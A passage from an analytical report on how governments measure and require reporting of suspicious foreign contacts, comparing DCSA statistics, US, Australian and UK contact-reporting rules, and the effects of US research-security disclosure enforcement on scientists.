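| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" | Unknown |
| 2024 | More than 32,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 9–12% |
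| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 | About 13% |

DCSA received nearly 50,000 "reports of suspicious activities" in 2018. The 2021 total, which comes from HSToday, was about half that, though DCSA may not have counted the same things in both years. The 6,026 incidents that DCSA called suspicious contact reports in 2018 are a worse basis for comparison because they had already passed its assessment, and using them would make reporting appear to have quadrupled by 2021. DCSA also accepted even-chance cases in 2018, so that year's yield would have been lower under the stricter test it used later.

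The 2024 figures come from an August 2025 speech by David Cattler, then DCSA's director. He said the agency had received more than 32,000 reports "last year" and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). He presumably meant fiscal 2024. DVIDS, the military's news service, gave the same numbers. Another DCSA official, quoted by Air University, cited 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of about 30,000. If "serious", "credible" and "incident" mean the same thing, the yield has been anywhere from 9% to 17%. Otherwise, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the yield rose in 2025, or even whether the number of real incidents went up or down.

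ExecutiveGov and Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026) summarized the fiscal 2025 results without explaining the drop in reports. A shrinking industry can't explain much of it, because DCSA oversaw about 13,000 facilities in 2018 and Cattler gave the same number in 2025.

If Cattler's "serious" reports are comparable with the incidents of 2025, DCSA discarded 28,000 to 29,000 reports in 2024 and about 19,000 in 2025, so roughly nine-tenths or more of the drop was in reports that it would have discarded anyway. That could be an improvement if FSOs stopped forwarding obvious junk. But it could also be a loss, because the early reports that help colleagues most contain little evidence, so DCSA will often discard them. DCSA could find out by rereading a random sample of the discarded reports from each year.

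### What a count is made of

A simple formula shows why the total is hard to interpret:

reports = (approaches × share noticed × share reported) + reports of harmless contacts

Here "share reported" is the share of noticed approaches that employees report. The security office sees only the total on the left. It can investigate each report and estimate how many were harmless, but the remainder is still the product of three unknown numbers.

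Two invented firms show how much this can hide:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches in a year | 100 | 25 |
| Share noticed | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of those reported | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **True reports** | **20** | **20** |
| Approaches the firm never hears about | 80 | 5 |
| Reports of harmless contacts | 20 | 80 |
| Total reports | 40 | 100 |
| Yield | 50% | 20% |

Both firms send in 20 true reports, but Firm A misses 80 of the approaches to its staff, while Firm B misses only five. Firm A still has the better yield because its employees report only when they are fairly sure. An inspector who ranked the firms by yield would therefore rank Firm A higher, even though it misses four in five approaches.

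Training can also raise the total number of reports, just as a warning about one ploy can raise that ploy's share of them. If Firm A's staff learned to notice 80 of the 100 approaches and reported half of those, true reports would double to 40 with no change in foreign interest.

In its fiscal 2018 edition, DCSA wrote that a suspicious contact report is both evidence of foreign targeting and "a success for a facility's security posture". That is true of a single report, but a facility with twice as many reports isn't necessarily twice as successful.

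The number of reports also doesn't show how useful they are. In 49% of the incidents DCSA counted in fiscal 2018, it couldn't identify the specific technology the collector wanted, up from 40% the year before. Vague reports may be part of the reason. Cyberattacks may be another, since they rose by 55% that year and often don't clearly show what the attacker wanted.

### When a company reports nothing

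A company with no reports may have had no approaches, or its employees may not have noticed or mentioned them. The more reports the company would normally expect, the more suspicious it is to have none.

Suppose the staff of a five-person subcontractor together receive an average of one approach a year, at random times. If they are as alert as Firm B's staff, they will send in an average of 0.8 true reports a year, and the chance of a year with none is e^(−0.8), or 45%. If they are more like Firm A's staff, the average is 0.2 and the chance is 82%. A single year without reports would not be surprising in either case. The difference is much clearer over five years, when the chance of no true reports is about 2% for the alert staff and 37% for the others.

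By contrast, a large contractor that normally expects 20 true reports a year would almost never go a whole year without one by chance, so even a single year without reports should worry an inspector.

Most facilities are probably closer to the small firm. The 22,000 reports of fiscal 2025 average fewer than two per facility, and the largest contractors presumably send far more than that. Many small sites must therefore be reporting nothing in a typical year without having done anything wrong. A DCSA staff member told GAO about asking a five-person company to describe its insider threat program and being told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." In a firm that small, this might catch a colleague who starts behaving strangely, but it won't catch a consulting offer sent to somebody's private email.

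### How quotas backfire

A target can raise the number of reports without anyone noticing more suspicious approaches. Suppose a company that wants more reports requires 50 a year from each site. A site with 20 true reports can fill the gap with 30 résumés, sales emails and conference invitations that strangers actually sent. The FSO meets the target, but has spent hours on paperwork instead of talking to engineers.

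If each of 12,500 facilities sent in just four more trivial reports a year, DCSA would receive 50,000 more, on top of the 22,000 it received in fiscal 2025. Its yield would fall from 13% to 4%, and analysts would have to read more than three times as many reports to find the same 2,900 incidents.

Rewarding low numbers is worse than rewarding high ones, because it can suppress true reports, while padding only makes them harder to find. If a site manager's bonus depends on having few security "incidents", the FSO has a reason to talk employees out of reporting, and the lack of reports will look like good security in the annual figures.

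A company can still compare its sites as long as it attaches no reward or penalty to the result. If one site of 600 engineers has sent in two reports in three years and a similar site has sent in 40, someone from headquarters should visit the first site and ask what employees there do with strange emails. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that the site makes brackets, which attract little foreign interest.

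### What inspectors can see

DCSA's inspectors judge the whole security program, and reporting is one part of it. At the end of a review they rate how effectively the company protects classified information, and the rating affects how long the company gets to fix any weaknesses. They file these weaknesses under headings from the NISPOM rule. GAO's breakdown is the best public evidence of what they find:

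| Type of weakness | Open in September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company procedures | 231 | 22.4% |
| Security training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% |
| Decisions about access to classified information | 162 | 15.7% |
| Reporting | 137 | 13.3% |
| Security of information systems | 111 | 10.8% |
| Ten other categories | 187 | 18.1% |

The reporting category also includes failures to report adverse information about employees, to name the person responsible for a violation, and to tell staff about their duties, so the number that concerned suspicious contacts could be anything up to 137. The table shows only the weaknesses that were open on one date. More than three-quarters had been open for 90 days or less, so inspectors probably found considerably more over the whole year.

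Inspectors can check only some of the steps between an approach and a report to DCSA. They can read the company's procedure, look at training records, and ask employees in private whether they know whom to call. They may discover that an engineer told the FSO about an odd questionnaire and the FSO never passed it on. But if the engineer told nobody, inspectors will find no record of it, so a company with a good procedure can pass its inspection even if employees are afraid to use that procedure.

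Inspectors also don't visit often enough. Pentagon guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months, depending on the facility. GAO found that DCSA completed under 40% of required reviews. GAO gives no year, but the figure fits fiscal 2023, when DCSA completed 3,618 reviews and was responsible for 9,611 facilities, a rate of 38%. It completed 4,692 reviews in 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. If the number of facilities due for review stayed the same, the rate has since risen to about 48%.

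Problems build up during the delays. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. Companies inspect themselves in the meantime, but DCSA staff in six of GAO's 12 focus groups complained about poor self-inspections. Some companies had "pencil whipped" theirs, ticking the boxes without checking anything.

A lack of reports is probably hardest to interpret at the roughly 5,000 facilities that keep no classified material on site. Their employees handle it at government offices or other companies, so they may be just as useful to a foreign collector as employees at facilities that do store it. DCSA oversees these facilities mostly from a distance, through a national center that had 11 civilian staff and 47 contractors in June 2025, or about one person for every 86 facilities. All 12 focus groups criticized the center. Its managers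 told GAO that they can measure outputs, such as the number of monitoring alerts, but struggle to measure whether the center's work improves security.

This lack of evidence can make it harder for DCSA to get more staff. In 2023 it requested more, and its recommended option included 230 more industrial security representatives, who conduct the reviews. The Pentagon office responsible for acting on the request told GAO in September 2025 that it hadn't adopted any of the options, partly because it lacked the data to go further.

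The completion rate can also improve for the wrong reason. In August 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that it planned to update the review timelines, among other steps, by the end of September 2027. Longer intervals for low-risk sites may well be sensible. But if a facility is due for a visit every three years instead of every 18 months, DCSA can meet its requirement there with half as many visits, so its completion rate will rise even though its inspectors see no more than before.

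### Better measures

**Simulated approaches** come closest to solving the problem, because the company knows how many it sent. Suppose both invented firms send their staff mock consulting offers, and employees report 20% of them at Firm A and 80% at Firm B. Each firm can then estimate how many real approaches its staff received by dividing its 20 true reports by that share, which gives about 100 at Firm A and 25 at Firm B.

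In practice the estimate will be rougher. If a company sends 200 mock offers and gets 30 reports, the reporting rate is 15%, but because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. If the company also receives 12 reports of real approaches that year, the estimated total of real approaches is between 60 and 120. To reliably detect a rise in the reporting rate from 15% to 20%, the company would have to test about 900 people each time, which most contractors could not do.

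A drill also can't imitate a collector who spends three months befriending an employee. Real approaches are often subtler than mock ones, so a good drill result tends to make the company too optimistic. The result also doesn't separate employees who missed the approach from those who noticed it but didn't report it. A company can ask the people who stayed silent whether they noticed anything, though some will say they did and just ignored it.

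**Time to report** is the number of days between the first contact and the report, and shorter is better. However, the figure leaves out people who never report. Suppose five employees report after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 days, for an average of 2.4. The company then promises not to punish late reports, and three more people come forward after 90, 120 and 200 days. The average rises to almost 53 days, although the company now knows about three contacts it would otherwise have missed. It should therefore count very late reports separately and treat them as a good sign, at least in the first year after the promise.

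Tracking **the share of teams that report** shows which teams are silent. Twenty reports could come from twelve teams or from just one, perhaps all from the same enthusiastic engineer. Small teams, like the five-person subcontractor, will often have no reports by chance, and some teams do work that attracts no outside interest. The measure works best for large teams that do sensitive work, tracked over several years.

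Yield is most useful for checking whether employees understand what to report. If 98% of reports are spam, the instructions probably need rewriting. But a company shouldn't try to maximize yield, because it also rises when employees don't report things they're unsure about, as at Firm A, and it changes whenever analysts change their test.

**Repeat reporting** is the share of people who, having reported once, report again the next time they are approached. Someone who felt humiliated by the security office probably won't, so a low rate may mean the office treats people badly. A high rate is weaker evidence, because frequent reporters may just be conscientious or have jobs that attract strangers. Real second approaches are also rare. A company could send another mock offer to everyone who reported the first, but in the example of 200 offers that is only 30 people.

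A security office can use **surveys** to ask employees whether they would expect fair treatment if they reported an approach, and whether they received any approaches last year that they didn't report. The second question is the only direct way to learn about approaches that employees noticed but didn't report. But employees who don't trust the security office have little reason to trust its survey.

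An old survey technique helps with this. Each employee flips a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" incriminates nobody. If 58% answer "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 8 come from the half of the staff who answered truthfully, so about 16% of employees have kept quiet about an approach. The coin makes this estimate less precise. With 400 employees, the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 26%. No survey can find approaches that employees mistook for ordinary business.

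A large company could reasonably run a drill and a survey every year and use the other figures to decide where to ask questions. A small one would learn more by asking each employee in person about strange contacts. Drill results shouldn't become a target for managers, since a manager who knows the date can warn the team.

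## How do the United Kingdom and Australia handle contact reporting?

Australia has one government-wide contact reporting scheme, under which staff report contact that is suspicious, ongoing, unusual or persistent. The UK's main vetting agency publishes a list of personal changes that clearance holders must report, but it lets departments and employers set most of the rules on foreign friends and strange approaches.

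### Australia's test

The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, manages the Contact Reporting Scheme. Departments collect the reports and pass them on. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2024) expects military and civilian staff, and people working under contract, to report two things:

- contact with foreign officials or other foreign nationals that is suspicious, ongoing, unusual or persistent
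- any attempt by a person or group, "regardless of nationality", to get official information they don't need.

The second item is close to the American duty to report suspicious approaches. It covers all official information, so it is broader than SEAD 3's item on elicitation.

In the first item, "suspicious", "unusual" and "persistent" describe how the other person behaves, but "ongoing" only describes how long the contact lasts. An Australian official who phones a Brazilian friend from graduate school every Sunday has ongoing contact with a foreign national, even if the friend has never asked about the official's work. *Reporting changes*, a list from AGSVA, the agency that vets Australian clearance holders, adds "regular". Read literally, the Australian test therefore includes a duty to report foreign contacts. This duty is wider than SEAD 3's because it applies whether or not the two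 people are close or have told each other anything private.

Defence's reporting form doesn't quite match this. To file a contact report, an employee selects the option for an approach that was suspicious or "of security concern". Few people would choose that for an old friend, and many probably don't report such friendships.

The rules also differ on who the other person has to be. Defence's counterintelligence principle uses the same four words but applies them to "external parties", which includes Australians. The Victorian Government asks its staff to report such contact with "anyone, including foreign nationals". It also lists warning signs, such as being introduced to a second person who is equally interested in the employee's work. Victoria's wording would suit the radar engineer's case best, because she didn't know who the consulting firm's client was.

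Contact at work can also be ongoing, so a strict reading would require a report after every meeting with a foreign partner. James Cook University's *Foreign Contact Concern Report*, a form with much the same test, exempts official meetings if someone keeps a formal record of the topics.

### Who reports in Australia, and to whom

In September 2019 the Australian Department of Defence prepared a statement for an ABC journalist that all government employees had to report such contacts. The emails containing the statement, released under freedom of information law, also include internal notes that extended the duty to contractors, consultants and outsourced service providers. They attributed it to the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's security rules for its own departments and agencies.

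Defence's own framework is less strict. Under it, all personnel "should" report contacts of concern, but only clearance holders "are required to" report certain foreign contacts. Defence marks its mandatory provisions with the word "must", which doesn't appear in the principle on contact reporting. The Tasmanian Government's *Ongoing suitability assessment* makes the same distinction explicitly, requiring contact reporting for cleared staff and recommending it for everyone else.

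Clearance holders must also tell AGSVA about changes in their own lives, including new relationships, relatives living abroad, business with overseas companies, foreign travel, a new mortgage, active support for a political cause and a change of religion. They must also report a change of gender, which the British vetting agency says is "not a national security concern". This disagreement between close allies suggests that such lists depend more on officials' judgment than on evidence about who becomes a spy.

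Defence's security and counterintelligence staff assess the reports they receive and forward them to ASIO where necessary. ASIO uses them to work out whom foreign services are targeting. Defence also prompts travelers to remember contacts, using a debriefing guide with questions about whether anyone abroad took an excessive interest in their job or proposed staying in touch, and whether any tourists they met didn't seem genuine. Asked these questions, an employee may well mention a friendly hotel guest they wouldn't otherwise have reported.

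The framework's general rules bind contractors through their contracts. Defence officials who award a contract should consider whether there is a specific reason to include the framework, and a contractor who ignores it once it is included may be in breach. American contract officers have less discretion, because a federal regulation binds every cleared company. But the duties AGSVA imposes apply to the clearance holder personally, so they also cover a contractor's cleared engineers. Their employer can sponsor their clearances only if it belongs to the Defence Industry Security Program, the scheme for companies that work with Defence.

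Defence's own staff who depart from the framework through a serious error of judgment may face performance management, administrative action or, in some circumstances, discipline. AGSVA's list doesn't mention a penalty for failing to report.

The PSPF changes every year, and the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* dates the latest version to 1 July 2026. The department's *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) lists training on countering foreign interference and tighter limits on posting clearance details online among the release's contents. Defence's contact reporting principle still dates from July 2020, and Defence warns that only the copy on its internal network is sure to be current.

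### ASIO's portal for companies

ASIO also takes reports from businesses and universities through a website called NITRO (Notifiable Incidents, Threats and Reportable Observations). The Australian Department of Education's *Australian National Security Architecture* describes it as the place to report suspected threats to "privileged information or sensitive capabilities". The information need not be classified, so an engineer at a private company with no government work could use the site.

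ASIO asks people to go to their own security manager first. They can report directly to ASIO if they don't have a suitable one or if their concern "is not resolved", so an employee still has somewhere to go if her security manager dismisses her report or her start-up has no security team. Despite the word "notifiable", the portal's front page invites reports and doesn't mention any duty to report.

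### Britain's list of life changes

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, provides most British clearances. The main levels, from lowest to highest, are the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). UKSV's *Change of Personal Circumstances* lists what their holders must report:

| Change | Who must report it |
|---|---|
| Name or nationality | Everyone at CTC or above |
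| New partner, or a divorce | Everyone at CTC or above |
| An arrest, caution or conviction, apart from minor traffic offenses | Everyone at CTC or above |
| A major change in finances, such as bankruptcy or a large inheritance | SC and DV |
| A new lodger, housemate or live-in employee | DV |

A partner can be of any nationality and doesn't have to live with the clearance holder. The list doesn't include foreign friends or suspicious approaches.

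UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance, updated in February 2026, adds a more general duty. Clearance holders should report anything they believe could affect their clearance, including loyalties or personal relationships that might conflict with their work. That would probably include a close friend in a foreign defense ministry but not a foreign hiking companion. The clearance holder has to decide, so two colleagues with the same friend could both follow the guidance and reach different answers.

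Everything else depends on local rules, which UKSV tells clearance holders to follow. Some of these rules are public. In an undated leaflet, the UK Ministry of Defence tells its military and civilian staff to report any suspicious activity or approach, at home or abroad, to their local security officer. They must also know which countries are of "special" security concern and seek advice before they have close contact with someone from one of them. This nationality rule is much narrower than the American one and is meant to work earlier, though people rarely know in advance that an acquaintance will become a close friend.

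The National Protective Security Authority's advice, including "Think Before You Link", also reaches people without clearances, but private-sector staff have no duty to follow it unless their employer adopts it.

### The manager's role

British clearance holders can report changes to a line manager, a personnel security team or a company's security controller, and they may also have to send UKSV a form. DV holders and some SC holders complete a security appraisal every year, part of which their manager or security controller fills in. If a holder doesn't complete the appraisal after reasonable reminders, the department is expected to act and can suspend the clearance.

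The yearly appraisal is a good time to mention a contact that isn't on any list. But UKSV also wants vetting units, human resources and line managers to share relevant information, partly to help manage "staff performance". An engineer who has taken money from a fake consultant might reasonably hesitate to tell the person who decides her promotion.

An organization that loses confidence in a clearance holder can have the clearance suspended or withdrawn at any time. UKSV warns that hiding a mistake or incident will always be worse than admitting it. This warning gives people some reason to report, but much less than a promise not to punish them would.

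Contractors' staff have the same duties to UKSV as civil servants. The Ministry of Defence also gives them much the same instructions about approaches and foreign contacts, but they report to their company's security controller. The *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) set standards for companies that manage or sponsor staff at SC and above, and the government planned to apply it first to the ministry's contractors. The standards cover monitoring behavior, handling incidents, training, and "aftercare", the British term for checks on people who already have a clearance. The ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* page also lists a notice on contractors' continuing personnel security requirements.

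### The National Security Act 2023

The National Security Act 2023 creates no general duty to report an approach. It replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911 to 1939, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024). Its offenses concern what people do for a foreign power, such as assisting a foreign intelligence service or accepting a benefit from one. A British engineer could commit an offense if she keeps taking a consultant's money when she ought to realize that he works for such a service, but not by failing to report his first email.

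The Official Secrets Act 1989 is still in force. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence research security*, it makes it an offense to disclose certain kinds of information and applies to defense suppliers as well as the ministry. Because the Act covers disclosure, a British employee's duty to report contacts comes from her clearance, her contract or her employer's policy.

### The three countries compared

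| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Clearance holders and cleared contractors | Government staff, clearance holders, and contractors through their contracts | Clearance holders; other staff under local rules |
| Behavior that triggers a report | Attempts by anyone to get protected information or exploit a cleared employee | Suspicious, unusual or persistent contact with foreigners; anyone seeking official information they don't need | Set locally; the Ministry of Defence wants all suspicious approaches reported |
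| Relationships that trigger a report | Close continuing ties to foreign nationals, or recurring exchanges of private information | "Ongoing" contact with foreign nationals; new partners; relatives abroad | New partners of any nationality; conflicting loyalties |
| Who receives it | FSO, then DCSA and sometimes the FBI | Department, then ASIO; AGSVA for personal changes | Manager or security staff; UKSV for personal changes |
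| Main consequence of not reporting | Loss of clearance | Discipline, or breach of contract | Suspension or loss of clearance |

To see how much the wording matters, suppose the engineer in Munich worked for each country's defense department in turn and had the same five contacts.

| Contact | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| German landlord | No | Yes, read literally | No |
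| Austrian hiking friend | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Japanese researcher she met once | No | No | No |
| Recruiter who says he is in Singapore | Not yet | If he seems suspicious or unusual | If he seems suspicious |
| Indian partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three countries expect her to report her partner, and none expects her to report the researcher. They differ on the landlord and the friend, two people she sees regularly and has no reason to suspect.

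### Behavior or relationship?

The British approach produces the fewest reports about harmless foreigners, but a list of worrying countries misses a collector who uses somebody from another country. The hiking friend could be such a person. The Australian approach would give the security office a fuller record but place a greater burden on people with family abroad.

Some behavior is also easier to recognize than the word "suspicious" implies. An employee can see that a recruiter who writes four times without getting an answer is persistent, without guessing who he works for. She can usually also tell whether a stranger needs the information he is asking for. Triggers like these avoid much of the guesswork that discourages people from reporting, and they don't depend on the contact's nationality. Australia's test would probably lose little if it kept them and dropped "ongoing", although the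 security office would then hear about fewer relationships that a foreign service might later exploit.

The three governments' published rules and figures don't show that either kind of trigger produces more or better reports. In 2019 the ABC journalist asked how many contact reports Defence staff had filed that year, in 2018 and in 2010, and whether the number was rising. Defence's notes said it would be inappropriate to comment on statistics, partly because the department didn't own the scheme. The foreign ministry, asked the same questions, drafted a reply that called the numbers "sensitive and not for public release". DCSA publishes American totals, but they count suspicious contacts, so they can't show what the reports about foreign friends have achieved.

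Publishing national totals wouldn't settle the question either, since the three countries attract different collectors and have different workforces. A department could run a fairer test by giving half its offices the current Australian wording and the other half a version without "ongoing". After two years, it could compare how many reports from each half led to a warning, an investigation or help for an employee. It could also compare the hours that staff and analysts spent on the other reports, to see how much extra work the word "ongoing" created.

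## What happened when disclosure duties reached university researchers?

US research funders uncovered some real conflicts of interest, but they and the Justice Department also frightened many scientists whom nobody had accused of anything. After 2018, scientists with past collaborators in China saw their work lose influence compared with that of similar colleagues. In one survey, nearly half of grant holders of Chinese descent said they wanted to avoid federal grants. The government's enforcement of the rules and wider tension between the US and China probably contributed more to these effects than the disclosure forms themselves.

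### What researchers must disclose

A scientist who applies for federal research money must list her other funding, outside positions and foreign ties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, says it uses the answers to check whether someone else is already paying for the project, whether the applicant has time for it, and whether her financial interests could bias it. A research security guide from Dimensions (2024), a research data company, quotes this explanation.

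Disclosing outside commitments is different from reporting an approach. Suppose a chemist at a state university runs a laboratory in Munich every summer with money from a German foundation. She must disclose the post and the money on her next grant application, though nobody has done anything suspicious. If a stranger at a conference offers her cash for unpublished data and she refuses, she has nothing to add to the form, because it covers only her own commitments. A university that relies on disclosure forms will therefore miss most approaches to its staff.

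Funders already asked for much of this information, but their requirements varied. On 14 January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which told funding agencies to strengthen and standardize their disclosure rules. The memorandum covers people who lead federally funded projects, among others, according to the White House's *President Trump Takes Bold Action to Strengthen the Security and Integrity* (2021). Agencies also had to set consequences for violations and, where the law allowed, share information about violators, as COGR's *Summary of NSTC Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* explains. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must certify that they have a research security program.

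The Biden administration kept the memorandum and published guidance on it in January 2022. Later that year, the CHIPS and Science Act wrote part of the policy into law. Applicants must now certify that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", the Act's term for certain foreign schemes, such as those that require scientists to hide the arrangement from their employer. Standard definitions and a common biographical form, which a University of Maryland timeline dates to November 2023, came after the most aggressive enforcement had ended.

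### The China Initiative

In the fall of 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that also covered universities. It led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. The department announced the program's end on 23 February 2022. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, argued that the program had found very little evidence, if any, of stolen trade secrets.

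Many of the academic cases concerned what scientists had left off their forms. In one, agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the day Trump signed NSPM-33. Prosecutors said he had omitted Chinese affiliations from an application for an Energy Department grant, and charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return. Courthouse News reported that the US attorney at the time said it was legal to work with foreign researchers but illegal to lie about it.

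Chen pleaded not guilty, and a judge dismissed the case at the prosecutors' request on 20 January 2022. By then the office had a new US attorney, Rachael Rollins. She said in *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* that her office had new information about whether the alleged omissions were material, meaning whether they could have affected the grant decision, and that it could no longer prove its case.

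The next day, the government agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, a former University of Arkansas professor, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Ang agreed to plead guilty to the remaining count, making a false statement to the FBI.

### Franklin Tao's blank form

The case against Feng "Franklin" Tao, a tenured chemist at the University of Kansas, also failed over materiality, but only after a trial and an appeal. According to the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (Moritz, 2024), a visiting scholar quarreled with Tao over authorship and threatened to report him as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. He ignored her, and she sent the FBI an anonymous tip, then impersonated other people to make more accusations.

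The FBI found no evidence of espionage, but it found that Tao had a second job. In January 2018, China's education ministry had chosen him for a talent program, and Fuzhou University then sent him a draft contract for five years of full-time work. Tao asked a Kansas colleague whether he could split his time between two universities, but pretended that the other one was in Germany. The colleague told him to talk to his department chair. Instead, Tao arranged a semester off from teaching and began recruiting for a laboratory in Fuzhou. That September, he left the disclosure section of Kansas's annual form blank and certified that the form was complete. He spent most of the following months in China, until his arrest in August 2019.

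Prosecutors brought ten charges, seven of wire fraud and three of false statements, and dropped two before trial. In 2022 a jury convicted him on four of the remaining eight and acquitted him on the rest. The trial judge then threw out three of the convictions. That left one false-statement conviction, for the blank form, and she sentenced him to time served and two years of supervised release.

On 11 July 2024, the appeals court overturned that conviction too, by two votes to one. The form was an internal university document. Kansas had sent its last grant proposals for Tao in October and December 2017, before the ministry chose him, and the agencies had funded both before he filled in the form. His answer therefore had no funding decision left to influence. The dissenting judge thought it was enough that the agencies would want such information when awarding grants.

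The ruling didn't clear Tao of hiding the job. The court assumed for the sake of argument that his form was false, and the story about Germany suggests that he knew the offer was a problem. Kansas had good reason to want to know that a full-time professor planned to work full-time elsewhere. But that was a dispute between an employee and his employer, and the federal criminal case over it took almost five years from his arrest to resolve.

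### What Chinese-American scientists said

Cases like these may also have a chilling effect on people nobody has investigated, leading them to give up lawful activity because they fear how a rule will be applied to them. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect by surveying 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022.

According to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a university research center's summary of the paper, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. Of those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants could give several reasons:

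- 84% feared legal liability if they made mistakes in forms and disclosures.
- 65% worried that their work with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion.

The first figure is the most direct evidence that disclosure duties can discourage lawful work, but the sample wasn't random, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey also ran while Chen's case was collapsing and the China Initiative was ending, and there was no earlier round for comparison. It recorded intentions rather than actual applications.

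Xie and colleagues also used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75% increase after the Initiative began. If the 75% covers 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by 6–7% a year until then, a rate that would have added only about 21% by 2021. Departures evidently sped up, but the pandemic, which fell in those three years, and China's heavy spending to attract scientists may also have contributed.

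Another survey, published in the Committee of 100's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), had a comparison group. The Committee, a Chinese-American organization, and the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists of Chinese and other descent at leading US universities. Inside Higher Ed reported that among those who weren't US citizens, 42.1% of the Chinese scientists said the Initiative and related FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7.1% of the others. A gap that large is hard to explain by the troubles foreign researchers face in general. But the question named the Initiative, which may have led some respondents to blame it for worries that had other causes.

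### Scientists' output after the NIH investigations

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured what scientists published rather than surveying how they felt. In August 2018, the director of NIH wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency began investigating grant holders. By July 2021, the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at 93 or more institutions, and 90% of them concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

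The study compared two groups of US life scientists. The first was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 who had published with foreign colleagues elsewhere but never with anyone in China. The study measured how much more the first group's output changed after 2018 than the second's. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' output equally, such as a general fall in research funding.

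The China group's output of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, fell by about 2% relative to the other group's. Citations of those papers fell by about 10%. The two groups had followed similar trends until the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic.

Few of these scientists could have been under investigation. Even if all 214 had belonged to the China group, they would have made up only 0.6% of it, too few to explain the whole drop. The effect was also no different at universities with publicly known investigations than at others. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they could legally keep working with Chinese colleagues on federally funded projects but thought it too risky, because officials might scrutinize any reporting mistake. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

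The fall in citations is harder to interpret. The papers may have been worse, or other scientists may have become less willing to cite them. China's pandemic restrictions could also explain part of the later drop, since they affected scientists with Chinese partners most.

### Forms, prosecutions or politics?

Neither study isolates the effect of the disclosure rules. NIH's investigations and the China Initiative began within months of each other, while relations between the two countries were getting worse. The evidence for each possible cause has a gap:

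| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure forms | 84% of those avoiding federal grants feared mistakes on forms | They may have feared prosecution more than paperwork |
| NIH investigations | Citations fell more in fields that depend on NIH money | They also fell more in fields with many Chinese partners |
| Prosecutions | 42.1% of Chinese non-citizens said investigations affected their plans | The question named the China Initiative |
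| Visa policy | 86% of Xie's respondents found it harder to recruit top foreign students | The pandemic also kept students away |
| Wider tension | Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter US doctoral programs | Visa policy may be part of the reason |

The last figure comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a study of the effect of US–China tension as a whole. Students choosing a doctoral program don't usually have federal grants, so grant disclosure forms are unlikely to explain much of that fall.

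Jia's comparison group also suggests that the forms weren't the main problem. NIH asks about support from every country, so scientists with partners in France filled in the same form as those with partners in China. If the form alone were responsible, it should have affected both groups about equally. More likely, scientists with Chinese partners expected a mistake to have worse consequences for them. In Xie's survey, too, fear of investigations was only slightly more common than fear of anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe (67% and 65%).

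### The case for disclosure

Funders do need this information. A scientist can't give two universities all of her working time, and an agency shouldn't pay for work that another government has already funded. Tao's case shows that people do hide such conflicts. In August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations on federal projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). (A settlement doesn't prove the allegations.)

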